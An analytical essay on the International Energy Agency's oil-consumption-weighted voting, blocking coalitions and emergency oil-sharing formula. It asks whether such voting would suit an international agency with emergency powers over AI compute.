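# Votes weighted by oil consumption in the International Energy Agency, and whether they suit an AI agency with emergency powers over compute

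## The oil agency, its emergency task and what compute is

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that prepares its members for a sudden loss of oil. Sixteen industrial countries founded it in November 1974 through a treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (the IEP Agreement). Under the treaty, members hold oil in reserve, cut consumption in a severe shortage and share the oil that remains. Its unusual voting rule gives every country in the treaty's voting table three general votes and divides another 100 votes, called oil votes, among members according to how much oil each consumes.

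Under the voting rule, governments that use more oil get more votes in an agency that may have to ration it. A few countries also use very large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence, or compute, and an international agency could be given emergency powers over it. Do votes weighted by use of a resource suit an agency that must act on that resource in an emergency?

### The shortage of 1973 and 1974

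For much of the 1960s, oil-importing countries had little reason to worry about supply. Producers could pump more than the world bought, and the United States had spare capacity to cover a shortfall elsewhere. Richard Scott, formerly the agency's chief legal counsel, writes in *The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994) that rising demand had used up this spare capacity by the early 1970s. Any extra oil then had to come mainly from the Middle East.

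On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates the start of the Arab producers' oil embargo to 17 October. The producers refused oil to countries they regarded as Israel's supporters. Scott names the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa, while *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo*, in the history magazine Origins, also lists Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The producers also cut their total output by nearly a quarter, from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. Within a few months the reference price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65. The embargo lasted until March 1974.

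The cut in output probably mattered more than the list of embargoed countries. Oil from one source can replace oil from another, so companies could supply an embargoed country from elsewhere. The customers who would normally have bought that oil then had less. A writer in the American quarterly VQR noted that the companies had made reasonable efforts to spread the shortfall evenly. This displeased France, which thought its pro-Arab policies had earned it better treatment.

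Importing governments shared a problem, but each was tempted to secure oil for itself. While total supply stayed fixed, a country that secured extra barrels took them from other importers, and countries that bid against each other drove up the price for everyone. *Crude Realities*, a study of relations between the United States and Europe during the embargo, describes European governments seeking separate oil deals with individual exporters. The CIA (1973) reported on 14 December that Arab oil ministers had hardened their stance despite pro-Arab statements from several European countries and Japan, and that importers were "little closer to unity" on sharing supplies. Even the Dutch, who were under embargo, so far preferred company manoeuvres and quiet European help to American promises. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, said competition for oil among consumer countries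 could stimulate an arms race.

The main oil importers belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the economic organisation of the industrial market economies, and its European members had a scheme for sharing oil products in an emergency. Ships and aircraft would get their fuel first. Ninety per cent of the rest would go to countries in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would allot the remaining ten per cent to countries in serious difficulty. The scheme could start only by a unanimous decision of the OECD Council, and nobody officially proposed starting it.

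Scott thinks it was perhaps unreasonable to expect unanimity to work among countries with such divergent interests. Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first executive director, saw lack of information as the decisive cause, though he also mentioned trust in the flexibility of the oil market and worry about offending exporters. If Lantzke was right, a better voting rule alone would not have rescued the European scheme. The IEA's founders addressed both problems by changing the voting rule and building a permanent system for collecting oil data.

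### An agency inside the OECD

The OECD offered the IEA's founders a staff, a building, legal status and experience with energy statistics, and every prospective member already belonged to it. But the OECD Council required unanimity, so a country that stayed out of the new scheme could have blocked it there. The founders therefore made the IEA an autonomous agency within the OECD, with its own treaty, governing body and voting rules.

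The agency's founders chose a binding treaty because they had seen looser commitments fail. European governments had accepted a recommendation to hold 90 days of oil stocks but entered the crisis with about 70. A government that gives up oil in a shortage also needs some assurance that others will do the same. Under Article 52 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (Likumi.lv's text, as amended in February 2022), the agency's decisions bind its members but its recommendations do not. A majority decision also binds the minority. The treaty places obligations only on governments, so a government that lacks the power to make oil companies comply has to pass national law to get it.

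Every member government sits on the Governing Board, the IEA's decision-making body. According to the IEA's *Structure*, ministers meet every two years to set the broad direction, and senior officials meet at least quarterly to decide how to carry it out. The Board usually works by consensus. The chair judges when a proposal has enough support and announces a conclusion, which stands if nobody objects. Scott argues that the voting rules still matter because members who know they would lose a vote do not hold out for long. That seems plausible, but it makes the effect of the voting weights hard to observe.

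The Secretariat is the agency's staff, led by an executive director whom the Board appoints. It collects figures on oil supply and consumption, and it issues a formal statement, called a finding, when a shortage has reached one of the treaty's thresholds. A finding starts the emergency measures unless the Board votes to stop or limit them. Governments therefore do not have to agree before the process begins. The need for such agreement had defeated the European scheme.

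Only OECD countries can join the IEA. The IEA's *Membership* page lists 32 members, and the IEA (2026) announced in February that its ministers had unanimously invited Colombia to become the 33rd. China and India, both large oil consumers, are outside the OECD. The IEA's history page lists them as association countries, a looser status than membership, and neither appears in the treaty's voting table.

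### The duty to hold oil

Each member must keep enough oil in reserve to manage for a set number of days without net imports (imports minus exports). The treaty set the reserve at 60 days and provided for a later rise to 90. According to the second volume of Scott's history, the requirement rose to 70 days in the middle of 1976, then increased yearly until it reached 90 days on 1 January 1980. It has stayed there since.

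The agency sets each country's stock requirement at 90 times its average daily net imports in the previous calendar year. A country with net imports of one million barrels a day has a requirement of 90 million barrels. The IEA's *Oil Stocks of IEA Countries* sets out the adjustments. The largest is a 10% deduction from stocks for oil that nobody can get at, such as the residue at the bottom of tanks, so this country must hold about 100 million barrels. Ordinary commercial stocks count towards the total, as does oil in another country under an agreement between the two governments. A company can also buy a "ticket", a right to purchase somebody else's surplus oil in a crisis.

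A country can meet this formula and still be badly prepared. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *International Energy Agency* (1989) that most members technically complied but many lacked 90 days of accessible emergency stocks. In January 1988, three of the 18 net importers missed even the formal requirement.

A member's duty to hold oil stocks depends on its net imports, while its oil votes depend on its consumption. A net exporter such as Canada therefore has oil votes but does not have to hold stocks. The votes correspond more closely to what members contribute in a collective action, when they agree to release emergency stocks together. The IEA explains that each country's share of the release depends on its share of the members' total oil consumption.

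### How international bodies vote

A voting rule sets how many votes each state has and how many votes a decision needs. The United Nations General Assembly gives every state one vote, which follows from the legal doctrine of sovereign equality. This protects small states and avoids arguments about who should count for more. It works less well when a decision burdens some members far more than others, because the less affected members can outvote the minority that would bear most of the burden.

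Unanimity removes that danger because no state has to accept an obligation it has voted against. Governments therefore tend to insist on unanimity for new commitments. But it also lets one state block all the others. The OECD reduces this problem by letting a member abstain, so that the decision binds only the other members. Abstention doesn't help much with sharing oil, since the country that abstains may well be the one with oil to spare.

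Weighted voting gives states different numbers of votes according to some measure of size or stake. In the International Monetary Fund the measure is mainly a member's financial quota, and in the IEA it is partly oil consumption. States that would bear most of the burden of a decision get more say over it, without each getting a veto. According to Scott, one lesson governments drew from 1973 was that votes should reflect members' economic interest in the subject of the decision. But somebody has to choose the measure and keep it up to date, and a very large member may come to dominate.

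Suppose five countries vote on whether each should cut its oil use by a tenth. One uses 60% of the oil and the other four use 10% each. The result can depend on whether votes are weighted by oil use.

| Rule | What can happen |
|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Three small countries can impose the cut, although the large one bears 60% of it |
| Unanimity | Any one country can stop the cut |
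| Votes by consumption alone, simple majority | The large country decides by itself |
| Majority of countries and majority of consumption | The large country needs two others, and the others need the large country |

An ordinary majority in the IEA also requires both enough voting weight and enough member countries. The weights are less unequal, because the general votes dilute the oil votes.

### Compute and emergency power over it

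Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Training a system takes an enormous number of calculations on example data, which gradually adjust the system's internal settings. Running the finished system takes more calculations each time somebody uses it. One can measure a country's compute by the chips it has or by the calculations those chips perform over a year. The second measure is closer to oil consumption, which is also an amount used over time. Unlike oil, however, unused compute cannot be stored, so the calculations a chip could have done while idle are lost.

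An emergency power over compute would be legal authority to restrict its use at short notice, without first negotiating a new agreement. If developers lost control of an AI system, or a new kind of system proved able to do serious damage, the agency could require members to stop training such systems, or to shut down the data centres running them, until the danger had passed. If a war or an earthquake closed the factories that make the most advanced chips, the agency could also ration the remaining supply among its members and reserve some for essential services.

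Rationing chips would be fairly close to the task governments designed the oil votes for. Heavy users suffer much of the shortage and make much of the cut, so their use is at least a rough measure of their stake. The rule suits an order to halt less well. The country that uses the most compute would have the most to switch off, which is a reason to give it a large vote, and the order might achieve very little without its cooperation. But the danger might come from that country's data centres and threaten people in countries with hardly any compute. Votes weighted by use would then give the government with the strongest reason to resist the order the most influence over it.

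## The voting table and how a vote is counted

Article 61 of the IEP Agreement sets out which decisions need a majority and which need unanimity. Article 62 gives each country its votes and fixes the voting thresholds. The numbers change when countries join. The table below follows the text on Likumi.lv, as amended on 20 February 2022, the day Lithuania became a member. Countries with equal votes share a row, and every row except the last gives figures per country.

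| Country | General votes | Oil votes | Combined votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Japan | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Germany | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| France | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Italy, United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Canada | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mexico, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Australia, Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye | 3 | 1 | 4 |
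| Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Portugal, Slovakia | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total for all 30 countries | 90 | 100 | 190 |

Scott explains that the agency based the oil votes on each country's percentage of the members' oil consumption in 1973. It rounded the percentages to whole numbers and adjusted one or two so that they added up to 100. One oil vote therefore represents roughly one per cent of the group's consumption in that year, and nine countries have no oil votes.

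The general votes dilute the oil votes considerably. The United States has 42% of the oil votes but only 24% of the combined votes, while the nine countries without oil votes have 14% of the combined votes. The dilution grows with membership, because each new country adds three general votes while the total number of oil votes stays at 100. General votes made up 32% of the total when the treaty had 16 members and make up 47% now. The American share of combined votes fell from 34% to 24% over the same period, mostly because of the new general votes. If the United States had kept all 48 of its original oil votes, its share would still have dropped to 27%.

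Two of the agency's 32 members do not appear in the table. One of them, Norway, takes part under a separate agreement. For ordinary majority decisions outside the emergency chapters, the Governing Board counts it as having three general votes and no oil votes, which raises the totals to 93 general votes and 193 combined votes, according to Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (2022), an issue of the Dutch official treaty series.

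Latvia is missing because it joined later, on 14 November 2024 according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu* (2024), the law by which Latvia's parliament approved the treaty, refers to the February 2022 text, which gives Latvia no votes. Estonia and Lithuania each received three general votes and no oil votes, and Latvia may well have received the same. The calculations below use the 30 countries and 190 votes of February 2022.

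### Decisions that need unanimity

Under Article 61, a majority can decide how to manage the oil programme, settle procedural questions and make recommendations. Managing the programme includes applying obligations that the treaty already spells out. All other decisions need unanimity, particularly those that would give members new obligations. A majority can settle the procedures for sharing oil, because the treaty already obliges members to share it. A duty to store natural gas would be new, so a single government could block it.

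These default rules apply only where no other article names a voting rule, and many articles do. A majority adopts the budget, elects the chair and decides whether to admit a country. Changing the scale of members' financial contributions, the voting table or the treaty itself requires unanimity, meaning the agreement of every voting member. A majority can therefore admit a new member, but giving that member votes takes unanimity because it changes the voting table. Since the treaty's first ten years ended, a majority has also been able to terminate it, although amending it still takes unanimity.

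The weights play no part in a unanimous decision, so a vote against a proposal by Luxembourg defeats it just as one by the United States would. Under Article 62, only countries that are "present and voting" count, and a country that abstains is treated as not voting, so abstentions do not defeat a proposal, however many there are.

A member can abstain without blocking a unanimous decision, but on Scott's reading of the treaty the decision still binds it, unlike in the OECD. A member that wants to avoid this must persuade the others to write an exemption into the decision, which Article 61 allows. The Board exempted Canada in 1976 and Australia in 1979 from one chapter of a long-term energy programme. Scott says the founders did not want members to choose which difficult decisions they would take part in.

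The IEA's page on its structure appears to misstate these rules. It says that activating the emergency measures specified in the treaty requires unanimity, but Article 22 requires unanimity only for emergency measures that are not in the treaty. Those in the treaty can start after a finding by the Secretariat, without any vote in favour. If the Secretariat has made no finding, Article 21 also lets a majority start them.

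### Counting a majority

A majority in the IEA requires 60% of all combined votes, which is 114 of the 190, and 50% of the general votes cast. Since every country has three general votes, the second condition means that at least half of the countries voting must support the proposal, or 15 if all 30 vote.

The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada) cannot pass a proposal on their own. They hold 104 combined votes, ten short of the threshold, and there are only seven of them. If any eight other members vote with them, the proposal has the support of 15 countries with at least 128 combined votes, so it passes.

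The 23 countries outside the G7 make up well over half the membership, but they hold only 86 votes combined and cannot pass anything alone. With the United States they would have 131 votes, enough to pass a proposal. Without it they would need at least three G7 countries, since even Japan and Germany together would bring them only to 113, one vote short.

A majority is possible without the United States, but it takes at least 19 of the other 29 countries. Those 29 hold 145 combined votes, 31 more than the 114 required. American support does not guarantee a majority. The United States and the 14 countries with the fewest votes would meet the requirement for half the countries but would have only 92 combined votes.

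### What an abstention does

Article 62 requires 60% of the "total" combined votes but 50% of the general votes "cast". When a country abstains, its general votes drop out of the count, but its combined votes stay in the total of 190, so supporters still need 114.

Suppose the United States, Japan, Germany and Spain abstain and the other 26 countries vote in favour. Every general vote cast supports the proposal, but it fails. The four abstaining countries hold 77 combined votes, so the supporters have 113, one fewer than the proposal needs to pass.

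Scott writes that abstentions would not prevent a majority from "otherwise being achieved". That is true only if the remaining supporters hold 60% of all the combined votes. If the United States abstains, the other countries need 114 of their 145 votes, or 79%. In this part of the count, its abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Abstentions can also help a proposal by reducing the number of countries it needs. Suppose the G7, Mexico and Spain, which hold exactly 114 combined votes, vote in favour. If nine countries vote against and the remaining 12 abstain, the supporters have 27 of the 54 general votes cast. The proposal passes with the support of only nine of the 30 countries. If the 12 had voted against it, it would have failed.

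The effect of abstaining depends on the voting rule and on which part of the count is close. In a unanimous decision, a government that abstains does not block the proposal. In a majority decision, a government with many votes may defeat a proposal by abstaining, but a small country that dislikes it usually does better to vote against it.

### The two special majorities

The treaty uses "special majority" for two different thresholds. Both apply mainly to decisions to stop or limit emergency measures, so a country that blocks such a decision usually keeps the measures in force.

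The threshold Scott calls the First Special Majority requires 114 combined votes and 68 general votes. It covers measures under the group trigger, which applies when the members together lose oil supply equal to at least 7% of their consumption. Twenty-two countries have only 66 general votes, so a decision needs at least 23. The 68 votes are three-quarters of the 90 general votes, rounded up. The founding treaty also required three-quarters, or 36 of 48 votes.

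The required 68 general votes are an absolute number, unlike the general votes in an ordinary majority. A country that abstains or stays away therefore counts against the decision in both parts of the count. Any eight countries can block a decision under this rule, even with only 24 combined votes among them, and so can a smaller group with 77 combined votes. The 23 countries outside the G7 are just enough to meet the general-vote requirement, but they are 28 combined votes short.

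The Second Special Majority requires 81 general votes and no oil votes. It covers the single-country trigger, which applies when one member's consumption would fall by more than 7%. Twenty-seven of the 30 countries must agree before the Board can refuse to share oil with that member. Scott describes this as special protection for a country under an embargo, since the others might see little reason to make sacrifices for it.

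The country in trouble therefore needs three allies to keep the sharing in force. In 1974 it needed only two, because the rule required all members but two. As the agency grew, such a country had more possible allies, and the Board raised the number to three in connection with Portugal's membership in 1980. Scott thought another large increase in members might call for a further change, but the rule was still "all but three" when the table reached 30 countries, and each accession decision in the Tractatenblad shows it at that level.

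| Rule | Combined votes needed | Countries needed | Fewest countries that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No threshold | All that vote | 1 |
| Majority | 114 | Half of those that vote | 4 |
| First Special Majority | 114 | 23 | 4 |
| Second Special Majority | No threshold | 27 | 4 |

Four countries are enough to block a decision under each of the three majority rules, but which four depends on the rule. Where combined votes count, the four must include both the United States and Japan. Under the Second Special Majority, any four countries can block. For example, Estonia, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg could block a decision to refuse oil to one of them, although they have no oil votes and only 12 combined votes. The United States, Japan and Germany could not block it by themselves, even with 72 combined votes.

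### Who can block an ordinary majority

A group of countries can defeat a proposal by voting weight if the remaining countries hold fewer than 114 of the 190 combined votes, so the group needs at least 77. The United States has 45, which is not enough alone. Adding Japan brings the total to 62, and adding Germany brings it to 72. These three still need a country with at least five votes, such as Spain, Mexico or Sweden. A country with four votes, such as Poland, would bring them to only 76, leaving the others with exactly 114, and the proposal could pass.

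The United States and Japan can also block a proposal without Germany if they join with France and Canada, or with Italy and the United Kingdom, because each of these pairs adds at least 15 votes. Without Japan, the United States needs at least four partners. Countries can block a proposal without the United States, but it takes at least ten of them.

Countries can also block a decision by number. If all 30 vote, 16 opponents are enough, because the 14 supporters are less than half. The 16 countries with the fewest votes can therefore block it together, even though their combined 55 votes are well below the 77 needed to block by weight. This defence does not depend on their oil consumption, but it weakens when some of them abstain, as the example of the nine supporting countries showed.

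The European countries now have more blocking power than the founders intended. According to Scott, the founders did not want the United States or the members of the European Community to be able to form or block a majority alone. The United States still cannot do either. But 20 of the 30 countries in the table belong to the European Union, the Community's successor, and together they have 89 combined votes. They cannot pass a proposal by themselves, but they can block one, both by weight and by number, if they all vote the same way, which they may not do in an oil emergency.

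In 1974 the United States had 51 of 148 combined votes, and a blocking group needed 60. It could block a decision with one partner if that partner was Japan, Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom. Canada had eight votes, which would have left the pair one short. By 2022 the United States needed three partners. The arrival of many small countries weakened its position considerably, although most of them have few oil votes or none.

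Adding even one small country can change which groups are able to block a decision. If Latvia has three general votes and no oil votes, the total is 193, a majority needs 116, and a blocking group needs 78. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain, with 77, could then no longer block. They would have to replace Spain with a country that has at least six votes, or add a fifth country.

### When one country can block alone

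Any body that copies this pattern gives each of its n members three general votes and divides another 100 votes by use of some resource, for a combined total of 100 + 3n. A majority needs 60% of the combined votes, so a country that holds more than 40% can block a majority alone.

If the country has r resource votes, its combined votes are r + 3. It can block alone when

r + 3 > 0.4 × (100 + 3n),

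which simplifies to

r > 37 + 1.2n.

For the 30 countries of 2022, the right-hand side is 73, so one country would need at least 74 oil votes to block a proposal alone. The United States has 42. A direct count gives the same threshold. With 73 oil votes and three general votes, a country would have 76 combined votes, and the others could still pass a proposal with exactly 114. One more oil vote would leave the others with 113, too few to pass it.

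The original voting table, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, lists 16 members. For that number, the formula gives 56.2, so a country needed 57 oil votes to block a decision alone. The United States had 48, so it could not do so.

A treaty can depend heavily on one country's consent even if that country has no formal veto. This treaty could enter into force once six states with at least 60% of the combined votes, or 89 of 148, had consented to be bound. Ten states had done so by the end of 1975, according to the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database, but they held only 70 votes. The United States added its 51 on 9 January 1976, and the treaty entered into force ten days later. The other states held 97 votes in total, so without the United States nearly all of them would have had to consent. The delay was less serious because signatories had been applying the treaty provisionally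 since November 1974.

Under the formula, each new member adds 1.2 to the number of resource votes that one member needs to block a decision alone.

| Members | Resource votes, out of 100, that one country needs to block alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 16 | 57 |
| 30 | 74 |
| 50 | 98 |
| 53 or more | No country can block alone |

A country with 44% of the resource could block every majority decision by itself in a body of five members, but would need several partners to do so in a body of 30. A large user therefore has more to gain from a small body than from a large one, regardless of how the members measure the resource.

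The number of general votes is a separate choice and matters just as much. With only the 100 oil votes in 2022, the United States would have held 42% of the total and could have blocked any majority alone. At the founding, one general vote for each of the 16 original members would have given the United States 49 of 116 combined votes, also 42% and enough to block alone. Two each would have given it 50 of 132, or 38%, just too few to block alone. The treaty gave each member three, which brought the US share down to 34%.

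## The oil-sharing formula and the vote that can stop it

In an oil emergency, a formula in the treaty, rather than a vote, fixes how much oil each IEA member gets. The sharing goes ahead unless the Governing Board votes to stop it. Votes weighted by oil consumption matter only when governments try to stop, change or start the measures, and some of those decisions are made without counting them.

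### What sets the measures off

Under Article 13 of the treaty, in Likumi.lv's text, the group trigger applies when the members together lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, daily oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their normal daily consumption. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7%, and the members share the oil that remains. If the loss reaches 12%, Article 14 raises the cut to 10%.

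The single-country trigger, in Article 17, applies when a loss of supply lowers one member's consumption by more than 7%. That country bears the first 7% and the other members make up the rest. A large region can also qualify if its oil market is poorly connected to the rest of the country.

Normal consumption means the average over the latest four quarters for which the agency has data. This base period stays fixed while the measures run, so a country that cuts its consumption during the emergency does not lower its baseline.

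The Secretariat has to estimate the loss, often before the missing tankers were due to arrive. According to Scott's history of the IEA, it uses detailed emergency data if companies and governments have sent them. Otherwise it takes a quarterly supply forecast, estimates how much oil the world has lost, and assumes that members lose their proportionate share. Both the forecast and the estimate involve judgement, so when a loss is close to the 7% threshold, the Secretariat's figure could be above or below it.

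Some shortages do not qualify for oil sharing even if they are large enough. Ulf Lantzke, then the agency's executive director, told governments in a June 1980 letter that the sharing system was meant for export cuts that producers make for political or economic reasons, and for interruptions due to war or major natural disasters. It was not meant for strikes, ordinary market fluctuations, companies' routine operating problems or shortages that would soon end anyway. Article 13 contains none of these exceptions. The Board later told the Secretariat to follow the letter, so the staff have more discretion than the treaty's wording suggests.

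### How the formula divides the oil

The calculation for the group trigger starts with permitted consumption, which is what a country may use after the compulsory cut of 7% or 10%. If the members' total permitted consumption exceeds the oil available, their emergency reserves have to cover the gap. The treaty divides this gap among countries in proportion to the reserves they must hold, and so in proportion to their net imports. Each country's share is its reserve drawdown obligation.

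A country's supply right is its permitted consumption minus its reserve drawdown obligation:

supply right = permitted consumption − (country's net imports ÷ group's net imports) × (group's permitted consumption − oil available to the group)

A country with less oil than its supply right has an allocation right, which entitles it to import the difference. A country with more has an allocation obligation and must supply the excess to other members.

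Suppose a group has three members. A normally consumes 100 units of oil a day, B consumes 50 and C consumes 10. A produces 60 units itself and imports 40, while B and C import everything they use. An embargo then reduces B's imports by 16 units a day. The loss is 10% of the group's consumption, so each country must cut its consumption by 7%.

| Units of oil a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
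| Normal consumption | 100 | 50 | 10 | 160 |
| Normal net imports | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Oil available after the loss | 100 | 34 | 10 | 144 |
| Permitted consumption | 93 | 46.5 | 9.3 | 148.8 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 1.92 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Supply right | 91.08 | 44.1 | 8.82 | 144 |
| Receives | – | 10.1 | – | 10.1 |
| Gives | 8.92 | – | 1.18 | 10.1 |

The supply rights always add up to the oil available, so the total that some countries must give equals the total that others may receive. If each country also draws its share from reserves, all three end up at 93% of normal consumption, even B, which lost 32% of its oil.

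Each country's supply right is the same whichever country the embargo hits. If A had lost the 16 units, its supply right would still be 91.08. It would have 84 units left and receive 7.08, with 5.9 from B and 1.18 from C. Exporters therefore gain little by singling out one member, provided the others honour the formula. After the 1973 embargo, this protection was probably the most valuable thing the system could offer its members.

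C gives up 11.8% of its normal supply and A only 8.9%. C imports all its oil, so it must hold larger reserves relative to its consumption, and the formula requires it to draw more from them. Oil votes depend only on consumption, so A would have ten times as many as C, although it gives up only about seven and a half times as much oil. The votes are a reasonable guide to the burden of cutting consumption, but a poorer one to the burden of using reserves.

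A net exporter has no reserve requirement and so no drawdown obligation. If it consumes 100 units, it may keep 93 and must give 7 to other members. The treaty does not prevent continued exports to countries outside the group.

The compulsory cut in consumption rises from 7% to 10% when the loss reaches 12% of group consumption. If B lost 19 units, just under 12%, members would cut consumption by 7% and reserves would have to supply 7.8 units a day. If B lost 20, members would cut consumption by 10% and reserves would have to supply only 4. The advantage is that reserves would last longer in the more severe shortage, because consumers would bear more of it, but a small difference in the estimated loss can change the measures considerably.

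The formula does not depend on the voting system. Israel has never had a vote in the IEA, but Scott describes agreements from 1979 and 1980 in which the United States promised to sell Israel oil according to the agency's formula if Israel could not meet its normal needs.

### What a country actually has to do

Governments choose how to restrain demand. They can lower speed limits, restrict driving to alternate days, limit heating, raise fuel taxes or ration fuel. A country that holds more than its required reserves may use the excess instead of cutting consumption. A country may also cut consumption by more than the treaty requires and draw less from its reserves than the formula assumes. The extra cut does not change how much oil it must give or may receive.

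The treaty has no formal penalties, but the formula indirectly penalizes countries that don't comply, because it calculates every country's share as if that country had made the compulsory cut and held the required reserves. If B had let its reserves run out, it would still receive only 10.1 units, and its consumption would have to fall to 44.1 instead of 46.5.

This works much better against countries that receive oil than against countries that have to give it. A loses nothing under the formula if it keeps its 8.92 units. Scott argues that members would comply because the system's collapse would leave them all as exposed as they were in 1973. That is a real incentive for a country that expects to need help later, but a weaker one for a country that produces most of its own oil, which is also likely to have the most to give.

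Companies own most of the oil, so sharing it mostly means sending cargoes to different ports. Each month, the Secretariat tells companies and governments which countries are short and which have too much. Companies first rearrange their own deliveries. If that isn't enough, the agency asks them for offers to supply or receive particular cargoes, and the executive director decides which to approve. Governments order companies to move oil only if these voluntary steps fail and a committee of member governments decides that compulsory action is necessary. The committee's decision binds the governments concerned.

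The agency depended on the companies for information as well as oil. By 1994 about forty of them were cooperating, and they handled an estimated 70% of the international oil supply. The companies had wanted legal protection first, because competitors who plan deliveries together may break competition law. In 1975 the US Congress gave them a conditional defence against antitrust claims.

An allocation right is a right to buy oil, at a price the treaty bases on comparable commercial transactions. The Board's early rules were also meant to prevent abnormal profits, but the Board dropped that language in 1983. Companies and several governments disliked managed prices, and companies had little apparent reason to volunteer oil for less than they could get elsewhere. Under rules the Board adopted in 1994, the buyer and seller negotiate the price. The formula therefore protects a country much better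 against being cut off than against high prices.

### Help for a single country

Suppose B had lost only 10 units. That is 6.25% of the group's consumption, too little to set off the group trigger, but 20% of B's own. B would bear the first 3.5 units, or 7% of its consumption, and have a right to the other 6.5. Article 8 divides the obligation to supply this among the other members in proportion to their consumption, so A would give 5.91 units and C would give 0.59. They could find the oil by cutting consumption, drawing on reserves or using any other means they chose.

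When a single country is short of oil, the others help in proportion to their oil consumption, which is also the basis for the oil votes. But those votes do not count in a decision to refuse this help. The Board needs 27 of the 30 countries in the voting table, whatever they consume. When the whole group is short, part of the burden depends on imports instead, but the vote to stop the measures does take account of oil consumption. The founders seem to have cared more about protecting an isolated country from the rest than about matching votes to each country's contribution.

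A single disruption can meet the conditions of both triggers. In the original example, B's loss of 16 units is 10% of the group's consumption and 32% of its own. If only the single-country measures went ahead, B would bear 3.5 units of the loss and could claim the other 12.5. Under the group formula, B receives only 10.1 units and is meant to take the remaining 2.4 from its own reserves.

### From a finding to action

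The Secretariat must make a finding when a shortage reaches one of the thresholds or can reasonably be expected to reach it. It has to consult oil companies first, and it must state the expected loss for each country and for the group. Article 19 then sets a timetable:

1. Within 48 hours, the Management Committee, made up of senior officials from every member government, meets to check the data.
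2. Within another 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board, including any disagreements among its members.
3. Within 48 hours of receiving the report, the Board meets to review the finding.
4. The Board then has 48 hours to reject the measures, put only part of them into effect or set a different deadline.

If the Board does none of these things, the measures count as confirmed under the treaty, and members have 15 days to carry them out. Confirmation can therefore take up to eight days, and action up to 23 days in total. Scott gives the limit as 24 days, perhaps because he counts the day of the finding. Redirected oil would take some weeks to arrive, so a country under embargo would have to rely on its reserves in the meantime. Scott expected governments and companies to start cooperating informally well before the deadlines.

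In a 1980 speech, *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, Scott called oil sharing a "more or less automatic system" that did not need political decisions. In his later history, he writes that activation is "not altogether automatic", because the Secretariat must judge the size of the shortage and whether it is of the right kind. The later description fits the treaty better, since somebody still has to find that a qualifying shortage exists.

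### Who can stop the measures

Under the special majorities, any eight countries can keep measures under the group trigger in force. When a single country receives help, it needs the support of only three others to keep it.

The 21 countries that hold all 100 oil votes could not stop the group measures by themselves. They have 63 general votes and need 68, so at least two of the nine countries without oil votes would have to join them. Large consumers can more easily use their votes to keep the measures going, and the United States, Japan, Germany and Spain could do so together. Votes are much less useful to a large consumer that has to give up oil, because it needs wide support to be released from that obligation.

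Scott explains that the founders wanted the Secretariat to decide on the facts whether a shortage existed, so they let governments overrule its finding only if about three-quarters of them agreed. A government that wants to delay the measures gains nothing by prolonging the argument, because they take effect when the Board runs out of time.

In a severe shortage, opponents of the measures have to win several votes. If the loss exceeds 12%, the Board votes first on the Article 14 measures and then separately on the Article 13 measures, so rejecting the 10% cut would still leave the 7% cut in place. The Board must then vote separately on help for each country that meets the single-country trigger. If opponents win, an ordinary majority can reverse the decision at any time.

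There is a good case for making the measures this hard to stop, because countries with spare oil have a reason to delay and a country under embargo cannot wait for them to agree. But the same rule makes a mistaken finding hard to correct. Eight countries that expect to receive oil could keep the sharing going even if the other 22 thought it was doing more harm than good. Preventing this depends mostly on the quality of the Secretariat's judgement, and also on the members' habit of seeking consensus.

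In February 1995, the IEA's Governing Board agreed that, even after a loss of 7%, it would normally consider releasing stocks and restraining demand before it turned to oil sharing. It also asked the Secretariat to take such measures into account when reporting on whether a shortage had reached the threshold. The Board stressed that the decision did not change the treaty. Once the Secretariat finds that a shortage has reached the threshold, the Board still needs a special majority to hold back the sharing, so eight countries could make it go ahead. But the Secretariat may be less likely to make that finding if it expects stock releases to fill the gap.

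### When the Secretariat makes no finding

The vote needed to stop the measures matters only once the Secretariat has made a finding. If it makes none, Article 21 gives members another way to start the measures. Any member country can ask for a finding, and if the Secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the country can take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the Board. The measures start if the Board decides by majority that the conditions are met.

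This puts the country asking for help in a much weaker position. After a finding, B would need only three allies to keep its help in force, but without one it needs a majority. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain could then defeat the request, although after a finding they could not block the same help even with 22 other countries on their side. Whether B gets help therefore depends heavily on a technical judgement by the staff, which Scott put at about 125 people in 1980.

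Article 20 covers long emergencies, in which the reserve drawdown obligations have reached half of the reserves that members must hold. The Secretariat again makes a finding, but this time the Board needs a special majority to adopt further measures, such as a larger cut in consumption. The eight countries that could keep the original measures in force could therefore also prevent the Board from strengthening them.

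In the example, the three countries must hold 9,000 units in reserve, which is 90 days of their combined imports. If they drew 4.8 units a day, they would take more than two and a half years to use half of that reserve. If the group instead lost 40 units a day, a quarter of its normal consumption, it would have to draw 24 units a day and would use half in about six months. The founders could reasonably leave this stage to a vote, because governments would have had time to see how the emergency was developing, and the founders could hardly have predicted in 1974 what those governments would need.

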